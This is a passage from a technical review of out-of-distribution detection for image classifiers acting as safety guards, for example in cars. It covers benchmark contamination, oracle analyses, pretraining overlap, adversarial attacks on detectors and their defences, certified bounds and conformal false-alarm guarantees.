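A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more features, so a new class is less likely to match a known one completely, though some still do. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a test collection of 5,879 images from 64 classes that are not in ImageNet. The best detector overall accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. A person might also confuse the seals with sea lions, but would seldom mistake a donut for a bagel.

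There is some theory behind this explanation. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as a single kind of medical image. They assume that training compresses each image x into features z that keep only what the labels require. Writing x_d for the information that identifies the domain, they prove that

I(x_d; z) = 0

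where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The features then reveal nothing about the domain, so a guard that uses them can't detect an image from a different one. Real networks compress less completely, and the proof concerns new domains rather than new classes, so it supports the explanation without proving it for horses.

Long training can also remove differences within a class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards their average late in training. The evidence on whether this harms detection is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing each class into a tighter cluster made detection worse, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment in which stronger collapse improved it, possibly because tight clusters make inputs that land between them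 easier to detect and inputs that land inside them harder.

### Unsure of the class, or unfamiliar with the object

A low confidence score may only mean that a familiar image is ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs that each show objects from several known classes. Networks were much less confident about these photographs than about other images of known classes. Confidence scores poorly distinguished them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

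Accepting an unfamiliar input is more dangerous for a guard than rejecting a familiar one. Li and colleagues tested four scores on 14 ImageNet networks, using ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average (its FPR95). Maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) each accepted more than 60%. All four scores did little better than chance on striped textures.

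Training several networks and measuring how much they disagree is a popular way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The networks are expected to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. But they disagree about which known class to choose, and they do so less as the training set grows. After millions of images of cyclists, every network may agree that a horse is a cyclist. Li and colleagues saw this effect with a related method, which estimates a range of plausible settings for a network's last layer. Detection got worse as they added familiar training data.

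### The oracle test

Li and colleagues measured how well a guard could do if engineers already had examples of the unfamiliar images. They trained a linear classifier on the last-layer features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on other images from the same collections. They call this classifier an oracle because it uses information that engineers don't have in advance. With four ImageNet networks, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the most difficult OOD images.

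They then used the oracle to divide the errors of the Mahalanobis distance by cause. Suppose the distance has an AUROC of 0.75, or 0.86 when it uses only the most helpful features, and the oracle has an AUROC of 0.90. Indistinguishable features account for the 0.10 between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect 1. Irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance, account for the 0.11 gained by using only the most helpful features. The remaining 0.04 has other causes.

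Li and colleagues chose the helpful features by finding the main directions in which the ID and OOD features vary together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two transformers tested.

Engineers can't make that choice for a kind of object they have never seen. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist images. Lee and Kang's hold-out tests showed a similar problem with scores fitted to outliers. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to discount unhelpful features using ID data alone, but on transformers they did only slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, or did worse.

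Larger networks reduced the error slowly. The largest of the 12 networks tested was a version of DINOv2, trained without labels on an internet-scale collection of images. With this network, the oracle still had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, which means it wrongly ranked a familiar image as more novel than an unfamiliar one in more than 5% of pairs. The best real detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

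### How much of the error is irreducible

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method can remove it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer.

A linear classifier can miss a difference that a simple non-linear score detects. Suppose a network has one feature, with cyclists at −3, pedestrians at 3 and horses, the novel class, at 0. A linear score places horses above one known class and below the other, so its AUROC is 0.5 if the two known classes are equally common. The distance to the nearest known class average is 0 for every cyclist and pedestrian and 3 for every horse, so it separates horses from the known classes perfectly. A linear classifier is much more capable with hundreds of features, but another detector could still have a lower error.

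Earlier layers may also hold information that the last layer has lost. People can tell a dog from a cat in an image, so the image contains the information needed to distinguish them. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports better detection from Mahalanobis distances computed on features at several scales. But Wang and colleagues had found that earlier layers made detection worse on ImageNet.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, switched off parts of networks at random and recorded how the networks' features shifted. In 19 settings with images, documents or text, a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only on familiar data matched it.

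The oracle's error may therefore not be irreducible, since another reader might reduce it. But even with a better reader, engineers would not know which differences matter before they have seen a horse, which explains much of the gap between real detectors and the oracle.

### What training on outliers costs

Outlier exposure can lead a network to learn additional features, but Li and colleagues found that it can also make the network less accurate. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outliers. Training with outliers improved detection for most sets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits.

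They then tested both networks on the known classes in images from other sources and in images altered by blur, fog or noise. The network trained with outliers was more than 10% less accurate under these covariate shifts, and it was also less accurate on ordinary test images. Training with outliers therefore strengthened the Detection premise but weakened Generalisation. A car's guard might become better at rejecting horses while the network became worse at recognising pedestrians in fog.

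Li and colleagues also found that an extra class for unknown objects works mainly on objects that resemble its training examples. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of unknown objects, detected bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice.

### Near and far results side by side

OpenOOD is a standard set of tests that separates near-OOD from far-OOD collections. For ImageNet, the near collections are NINCO and SSB-hard, which contains classes closely related to the known ones. The far collections are textures, iNaturalist and a broad set of photographs called OpenImage-O. The table gives the FPR95 results from Pasarkar and Dieng, averaged within each group.

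| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| GEN | 67% | 33% | 54% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| VNS | 62% | 24% | 55% | 52% |

The newest detector in the table, VNS, came ten years after the oldest, maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet, a guard using VNS accepts less than half as many far-OOD images as one using maximum softmax probability, but it still accepts 62% of near-OOD images, down from 73%. An average over all five collections would hide how small the improvement is on near-OOD images, which are harder to detect.

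On CIFAR-100, results for near and far OOD data are almost the same. Whether a dataset counts as near or far is partly a matter of judgement and depends on the known classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances with CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and used them to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was in the mid group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but in the far group for TinyImageNet.

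The newest results also depend heavily on the network. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested older and newer classifiers on many datasets, including their own Fi-ImageNet-1k, which they built from photographs that ImageNet's makers had mislabelled. The next table gives the FPR95 for three of these classifiers and the average for eight vision-language models, which compare images with written labels. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet, while EVA-02 and DINOv3 are large networks first trained on other data.

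| OOD collection | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 35.3% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 38.4% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 58.8% |

The figures for the three classifiers are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each collection, and engineers can't choose a separate detector for every kind of novelty they might meet. Even so, progress on NINCO is substantial. EVA-02 accepts about one in six NINCO images, compared with almost three in five for ResNet-50. But on Fi-ImageNet-1k, both newer networks still accept nearly two in three images.

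### Naming the unknown object

A vision-language model can act as a detector if engineers give it names for things outside the known classes. The model measures the similarity c between an image and each name, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Rozumnyi and colleagues convert each similarity to a weight, exp(c/0.01), and use the share of the total weight that falls on the outside names:

novelty = weight on outside names / (weight on known names + weight on outside names)

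Suppose an image of a horse has a similarity of 0.27 to "cyclist" and 0.30 to "horse", and much lower similarities to the other names. If "horse" is on the outside list, the weights are e²⁷ and e³⁰, and the novelty is 95%. If the list instead contains only "sofa", with a similarity of 0.15, the novelty is about 0.0006% and the guard accepts the horse as a cyclist.

The choice of names also made a large difference in the experiments. When Rozumnyi and colleagues took names from a general dictionary, keeping those furthest in meaning from the known classes, the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 74.6%. When they asked a language model, GPT-5.4, for 20 close relatives of each known class, the average fell to 58.6% and the best model reached about 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unknown objects, the average dropped to 13.8% and the best model reached 6.0%.

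These models had therefore learned most of the differences that the guard needed, which is further evidence against an irreducible limit. But the 6.0% depends on someone having already named the objects. A language model can add far more names than engineers would, but the extended list still missed about half of the unknowns in this collection.

### Known objects in the OOD tests

Faults in the tests have made detectors look worse than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined 400 random images from each of the most popular OOD collections for ImageNet. They found known classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% of those from a collection of species and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and other images had a known object in the background.

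One photograph in an out-of-distribution test showed a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a missed detection. A weaker network classified the bat as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. A test with many such images can rank the worse detector first.

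A detector that never mistook a novel image for a familiar one, and accepted 95% of familiar images, would still have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, because 41.6% of the images in that set are familiar and 95% of 41.6% is 39.5%. SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet, so the near column in the first table overstates the problem. When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 full collections with cleaned samples of them, the average FPR95 for EVA-02 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

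Contamination does not explain all of the near-OOD failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in NINCO for it by hand, yet VNS accepted 47% of the images in Pasarkar and Dieng's test.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is biased in the other direction, because it contains only objects that people had already mistaken for known classes. Building it also showed how hard such checks are, since 197 of the 474 images that earlier annotators had marked as containing no ImageNet class did contain one.

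### A detector that did worse than chance

Balachandran found a different fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class, and the detector's AUROC was only 0.326. But the network's training data and the familiar data used to fit the detector both contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar and the test counted this as an error.

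After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911. The score for an ordinary Mahalanobis distance detector also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937, so the fault was in the test rather than in one unusual detector.

The sign of the leak is that a linear reader with access to the labels separates the supposedly new class almost perfectly, while every ordinary detector scores below 0.65. In a trial with known answers, checking for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised a false warning in one of 32 clean cases. Balachandran then found the pattern in only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, and attributes it to the difficulty of that pair rather than to a leak.

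Engineers who test a guard by holding out horses could make the same mistake. To avoid it, they would have to remove horses from both the data used to train the network and the data used to fit the detector, including any horses in the background of images labelled "pedestrian".

### Does large-scale pretraining solve the problem?

The largest improvements on near-OOD inputs have come from pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before engineers adapt it to their own classes. Li and colleagues cite Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan's *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) among the papers that established this benefit. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a large pretrained transformer raised the best AUROC from 0.81 to 0.94.

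Critics reply that the "new" classes in these tests were often in the network's pretraining data. Many networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 21,000 classes that is the source of all the images in ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the known classes was hardly different.

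The 2026 results fit this explanation. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested five networks pretrained with ImageNet-21K's labels and two, DINOv2 and DINOv3, pretrained without labels. On NINCO, which takes most of its images from other sources, the two groups had almost the same average FPR95, 23.3% with labels and 23.7% without. On ImageNet-OOD, the averages were 30.0% with labels and 39.6% without. The groups also differ in size and in how the researchers adapted them to ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

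However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that overlap with it. The fur seals show that a detector can still accept a class that was in the pretraining data. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, and a transformer that kept the ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly. The detector that accepted 98% of them also used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but that transformer had been adapted to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Either the adaptation discarded the difference between fur seals and sea lions, or the detector failed to use it.

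The kind of pretraining also matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested five networks pretrained in other ways, four of them on captioned images. These networks were among the most accurate in the study but surprisingly poor at detecting new classes.

If pretraining on horses helps a car's guard reject them, that is a legitimate improvement to the guard. Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes matters when engineers use the test result as evidence about objects that nobody anticipated, because the result may apply only to objects that were in the pretraining data. When that data was gathered from the whole internet, it is difficult to find a test class that the network has certainly never seen.

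### Unknown obstacles in road scenes

Results for whole images don't transfer directly to a camera on a car. Under the definition that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, an image is OOD only if it contains no known class, so a street scene with a parked car would not count as OOD even if it also contained a horse, and horses were unknown to the classifier. A guard for road scenes has to score each pixel or region separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in their driving tests.

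A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is of little use at this scale. In an image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, the guard would wrongly flag about 100,000 familiar pixels. If the camera covers 60 degrees horizontally, a horse 2.4 metres long and 1.6 metres high fits into a box of about 46 by 31 pixels at a distance of 100 metres. The horse covers at most about 1,400 pixels, so even if the guard flagged them all, it would flag about 70 familiar pixels for each pixel of the horse. Accepting 99.99% of familiar pixels would reduce the false alarms to about 200 per frame, but the guard would then flag the horse's pixels only if they looked more novel than almost all familiar ones, which is unlikely if they resemble a cyclist.

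The danger depends on which class the novel input resembles. If the network labels a horse's pixels "cyclist", the controller still receives an obstacle, though perhaps at the wrong distance. A grey tarpaulin fallen from a lorry may resemble asphalt, and if the network labels it "road" and the guard accepts that label, the controller receives no obstacle.

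## Inputs altered to deceive the detector

A guard can fail by accepting a horse even when nobody has altered the image. An attacker can also change an image slightly to shift its novelty score. According to *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), earlier research on unfamiliar inputs had ignored attackers, and earlier research on attacks had started only from familiar images.

Altered inputs can cause two kinds of failure, which *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates with a car. An attacker can make an image of a foggy road look familiar, so that the guard accepts it and the car keeps its speed. An attacker can also make a clear road look unfamiliar, so that the guard rejects the image and the car slows down for no reason.

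If the guard accepts the foggy road, the Detection premise is false. Rejecting the clear road doesn't violate that premise, which limits only what the guard accepts. But an attacker who can cause such rejections can trigger the fallback at will, perhaps as sudden braking on a busy motorway, so the Fallback premise has to hold in situations that the attacker picks.

### The perturbation budget

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Write g for the novelty score, τ for the guard's threshold and δ for the change to an image x. An attack on an unfamiliar image succeeds if

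g(x + δ) ≤ τ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

and an attack on a familiar image succeeds if g(x + δ) > τ within the same limit. A common budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker move each number by up to 8. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that such changes do not alter what an image shows.

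Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the detector's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, where each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by 0.017. A guard that tolerates ordinary camera noise may therefore still fail under attack.

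The hardest tests alter both familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.2, an unfamiliar one scores 0.5, and an attacker can move either score by up to 0.2. Altering only one image leaves the scores in the right order, but altering both can change them to 0.4 and 0.3, which reverses the order. An attack can therefore push the AUROC well below 0.5.

### High scores that collapse

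In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed that small changes to either familiar images or outliers easily fooled the leading detectors. They proposed a defence called ALOE, which extends outlier exposure by altering both kinds of image during training.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then tested ALOE and other detectors with a budget of 8/255 and attacks aimed at each detector's score. The table gives some of their AUROC results for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD collections. Their own defence, ATD, trains a separate network to distinguish familiar images from real and synthetic outliers. It alters the familiar images and the real outliers during training.

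| Detector | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that scored best on unaltered images ranked almost every pair of images in the wrong order when both were altered. ALOE helped, but the ranking was still worse than chance in that test.

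Azizmalayeri and colleagues blame earlier optimism on small perturbation budgets and on attacks that targeted the classifier instead of the detector. A defence called OSAD, for example, had been tested with changes meant to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.813 under those changes to familiar images, but 0.544 under changes aimed at the detector itself.

### Defences that train on altered images

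HALO, the defence that Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose, also trains on altered familiar images and altered outliers. It penalises the network when a change within the budget shifts its output, and a further term in the training objective limits the loss of accuracy. The next table gives AUROC at a budget of 8/255, averaged over six OOD collections, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. ATOM is an earlier defence that alters only the outliers during training.

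| Training | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

ATOM's results show that resistance to one kind of attack does not carry over to the other. HALO had a higher average AUROC than the best earlier method that resisted both kinds, chosen separately for each collection. The gain was 0.03 on unaltered images, 0.09 when familiar images were altered, 0.07 when unfamiliar images were altered, and 0.05 when both were.

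HALO's absolute scores are still low for a guard. On near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.834 when no images were altered and 0.489 when both the familiar and the unfamiliar images were altered. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested exceeded 0.50 when both were altered.

The choice of training outliers matters even more under attack. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for familiar images and 3 for an unfamiliar class. Training places the threshold halfway between the average scores of the familiar images and the training outliers. If those outliers also average 3, the threshold is 1.5, and the guard accepts 7% of the unfamiliar class, or 31% if an attacker can lower each score by 1. If they average 5, the threshold is 2.5, and the guard accepts 31% without the attack and 69% with it.

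In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result and use an image generator to turn familiar images into outliers close to the known classes. They tested RODEO on one-class tasks, in which only one class of a dataset is familiar. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.693 under the strongest attack, which altered both familiar and unfamiliar images.

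Ordinary ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as generated outliers on CIFAR-10. But on handwritten digits, which look nothing like those photographs, AUROC under a slightly different attack was 0.428 with photographs and 0.946 with generated outliers. RODEO did badly on factory parts with subtle defects, where its AUROC fell from 0.615 to about 0.14 under perturbations limited to only 2/255.

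*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a method that avoids retraining the network. ROSS adds random noise to each of 25 copies of an image and computes an existing novelty score for each copy. It combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more.

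More noise worsens detection on unaltered images but can improve it on altered ones. In one series of tests on CIFAR-10, a little noise gave an AUROC of 0.912 on unaltered images and 0.189 when unfamiliar images were altered by up to 8/255. Four times as much noise gave 0.847 and 0.543, and ten times as much gave 0.588 and 0.505. The best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.588 for altered unfamiliar images, compared with 0.038 for maximum softmax probability without a defence, but its FPR95 was still 82%.

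These attacks targeted the underlying score, not the combined one. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself in a smaller test, but those attacks were slightly less effective.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report a much better result. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their detector's AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.947 under a standard attack. However, they used five general attacks designed to fool classifiers, and the OSAD results show how much testing with such attacks can overstate a detector's robustness. Li, Chang and Chen also measured an AUROC of 0.796 for ATD under the same standard attack, well above the 0.693 its developers measured when they attacked its score on both sides. These two figures are not strictly comparable because the test collections differed. An attack on the new detector's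 own distance score would be a more convincing test.

### Certificates for a neighbourhood

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) instead calculate an upper limit on the network's confidence that holds for every attack within the allowed range of changes. Their method, interval bound propagation, follows a whole range of images through the network. Cheng's robust box monitor uses the same kind of calculation around training images, whereas Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein start from an unfamiliar image and continue to the network's final confidence.

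Suppose a network computes two values from pixels p and q:

a = max(0, 2p − q)

b = max(0, p + q − 0.5)

The cyclist logit is 5a and the pedestrian logit is 5b. For an unfamiliar image with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, so the network classifies it as a cyclist with 62% confidence. With a budget of 0.05, a can range from 0.55 to 0.85 and b from 0.5 to 0.7. The cyclist logit can therefore lead by at most 5 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 1.75, so confidence in "cyclist" can't exceed 85%. By the same calculation, confidence in "pedestrian" can't exceed 68%. A guard that accepts only images classified with more than 90% confidence will therefore reject this image and every altered version within the budget.

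The limit is cautious because it combines the highest value of a, which requires p = 0.65, with the lowest value of b, which requires p = 0.55, and p cannot have both values at once. The real maximum confidence is 78%. The gap between the limit and the real maximum tends to grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network trained normally it makes the limit useless. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein therefore train the network to keep the calculated limit low on a set of outliers. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, and the training reduced classification accuracy somewhat.

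Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) avoid that loss in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* by dividing the work between two networks. An ordinary classifier chooses among the K known classes, and a second network, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability s(x) that an image belongs to any of them. They combine the two as

P(class k | x) = s(x) · p_k(x) + (1 − s(x)) / K

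where p_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k. If interval bounds prove that s stays below u throughout a neighbourhood, confidence there cannot exceed u + (1 − u)/K, whatever the classifier does. With three classes and u = 0.1, the limit is 40%. The drawback is that the guarantee depends entirely on the second network, which has to be simple enough for the bounds to be useful.

Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one given image. Certifying 1,000 photographs of horses would guarantee nothing about another photograph of a horse, or about one of a tractor. Engineers also can't certify a horse photograph that the guard already accepts, because the neighbourhood includes the unaltered image. The certificates limit confidence only around unfamiliar images, so they don't prevent an attacker from making a familiar image look unfamiliar.

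### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

An attacker can also alter an image of an ordinary pedestrian so that the network misclassifies it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such an alteration, as a guard would have to, is hardly easier than classifying the altered image correctly.

In this setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε for an image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right class or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

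1. Run the detector on the image received, z. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and use the class it gives there.

Suppose z is an altered version of x within ε/2 of it. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector gives the right class for every image it accepts in that region, so the new classifier is right too.

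Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong bits but correct only one.

The search makes the classifier impractical. With ε at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small image can take nine levels within half that distance, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers today are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% without rejection at 4/255, where the best classifier at the time reached about 79%.

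Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One was the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues had also proposed for detecting altered images. Its results implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later defeated many of these defences. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely, as the best certified accuracy was 37% at 8/255 with rejection and 39% at 4/255 without it.

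The theorem concerns altered images of known classes, so it sets no limit on how well a guard can detect an altered image of an unknown class, such as a horse. Rejecting an altered image of a pedestrian is a success under the theorem but an error in the tests of HALO and ATD. For a verified controller, rejection helps only if the alteration has pushed the network's error in locating the pedestrian past the limit in the proof.

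### When the threat matters on the road

The results above come from altering image files, and the usual budget lets an attacker adjust every pixel. In a car, the attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network. An attacker with such access could often replace the whole image, or perhaps send commands to the brakes, so protecting the connection matters more than making the guard robust to changes of 8/255. The threat is more direct when strangers supply the files, as in content moderation, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention as another use for these detectors.

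Attackers usually need to know the system well to deceive the detector. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images using a different network, HALO's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.692. It fell to 0.455 when they attacked HALO itself.

An attacker without access to the car's data can still change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes to every pixel does not cover it. Tramèr's proof does not cover stickers either. Putting one sticker on the left of a sign and another on the right makes two separate patches, so distances measured by the size of a single patch do not add up as the proof requires.

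Any car may encounter a horse or a fallen tree, even if no one is attacking its detector. Scores on unaltered images are the relevant measure for these cases, and defences against attack can lower them. In the HALO tests, ordinary outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.966 on unaltered images, compared with 0.911 for HALO. Engineers who expect no attacks on the camera data would do better with ordinary outlier exposure, even though it fails completely under attack.

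Average miss rates are a poor guide to the risk where attacks are plausible. If a guard accepts 1% of unfamiliar objects, about one in 100 of those it encounters naturally will get past it, but an attacker who finds an object it accepts can use that object every time. The attacker may not need to alter anything, since the best detector in Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet tests accepted 62% of unaltered near-OOD images.

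## What can be proved about detecting unknown inputs

Tests show how a guard handles the unfamiliar inputs researchers have collected, but engineers would like a proof that covers the rest. They can prove a limit on how often a guard rejects ID inputs using only ID data, but limiting how often it accepts OOD inputs requires an assumption about those inputs.

### Limiting false alarms

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analysed its use for detecting outliers, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) applied those results to the novelty scores of neural networks. The method's error bounds count every rejected in-distribution input as a false alarm,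 even if perception would have failed on it. The method has four steps.

1. Set aside n ID inputs that played no part in training, and compute their novelty scores. These are the calibration scores.
2. For a new input x, count the calibration scores that equal or exceed its score s(x).
3. Compute the conformal p-value: p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
4. Reject the input if p(x) is at most α, the chosen limit on false alarms.

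With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 1%, the guard rejects an input only if at most 9 calibration scores equal or exceed the input's score. A count of 9 gives a p-value of 10/1,000, which is exactly 1%, and a count of 10 gives 1.1%, which is over the limit.

The bound assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. If the new input is ID and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest, and ties can only lower that figure.

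The bound holds for any score, however bad. A guard that gave every image a random score would reject about 1% of ID inputs, but also only about 1% of OOD inputs, such as horses. A small p-value also does not show that an input is OOD. According to *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the input may be a rare ID example, or the training data may not have been independent draws from one distribution.

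The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, but they have only one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises conformal guarantees for this reason. With 999 calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution across possible calibration sets. Its mean is 1%, but about 46% of sets give a higher rate and about 7% give a rate above 1.5%. Novello and colleagues tested this theory with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the rates they measured closely matched the predicted distribution.

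A stricter threshold makes it less likely that an unlucky calibration set will push the false-alarm rate above the limit. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, the guard could reject a new input only if at most 4 calibration scores equal or exceed that input's score. The true rate would then stay below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average rate would fall to 0.5%, but the guard would catch fewer unfamiliar inputs.

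### Video frames and changing conditions

Consecutive video frames resemble each other, which makes the exchangeability assumption doubtful. At 20 frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 50 seconds of one road, so they are a poor sample of driving in general.

Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a detector for a simulated emergency braking system that combines the p-values p_i of the last N frames into one number:

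M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε · p_i^(ε−1) dε

M is large when many of the p-values are small. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, M averages 1, so it reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. Suppose a car drives into low sun and every frame for half a second has a p-value of 0.05. Ten such values give an M of about 2,100, even though about one calibration frame in 20 looks at least as novel as these.

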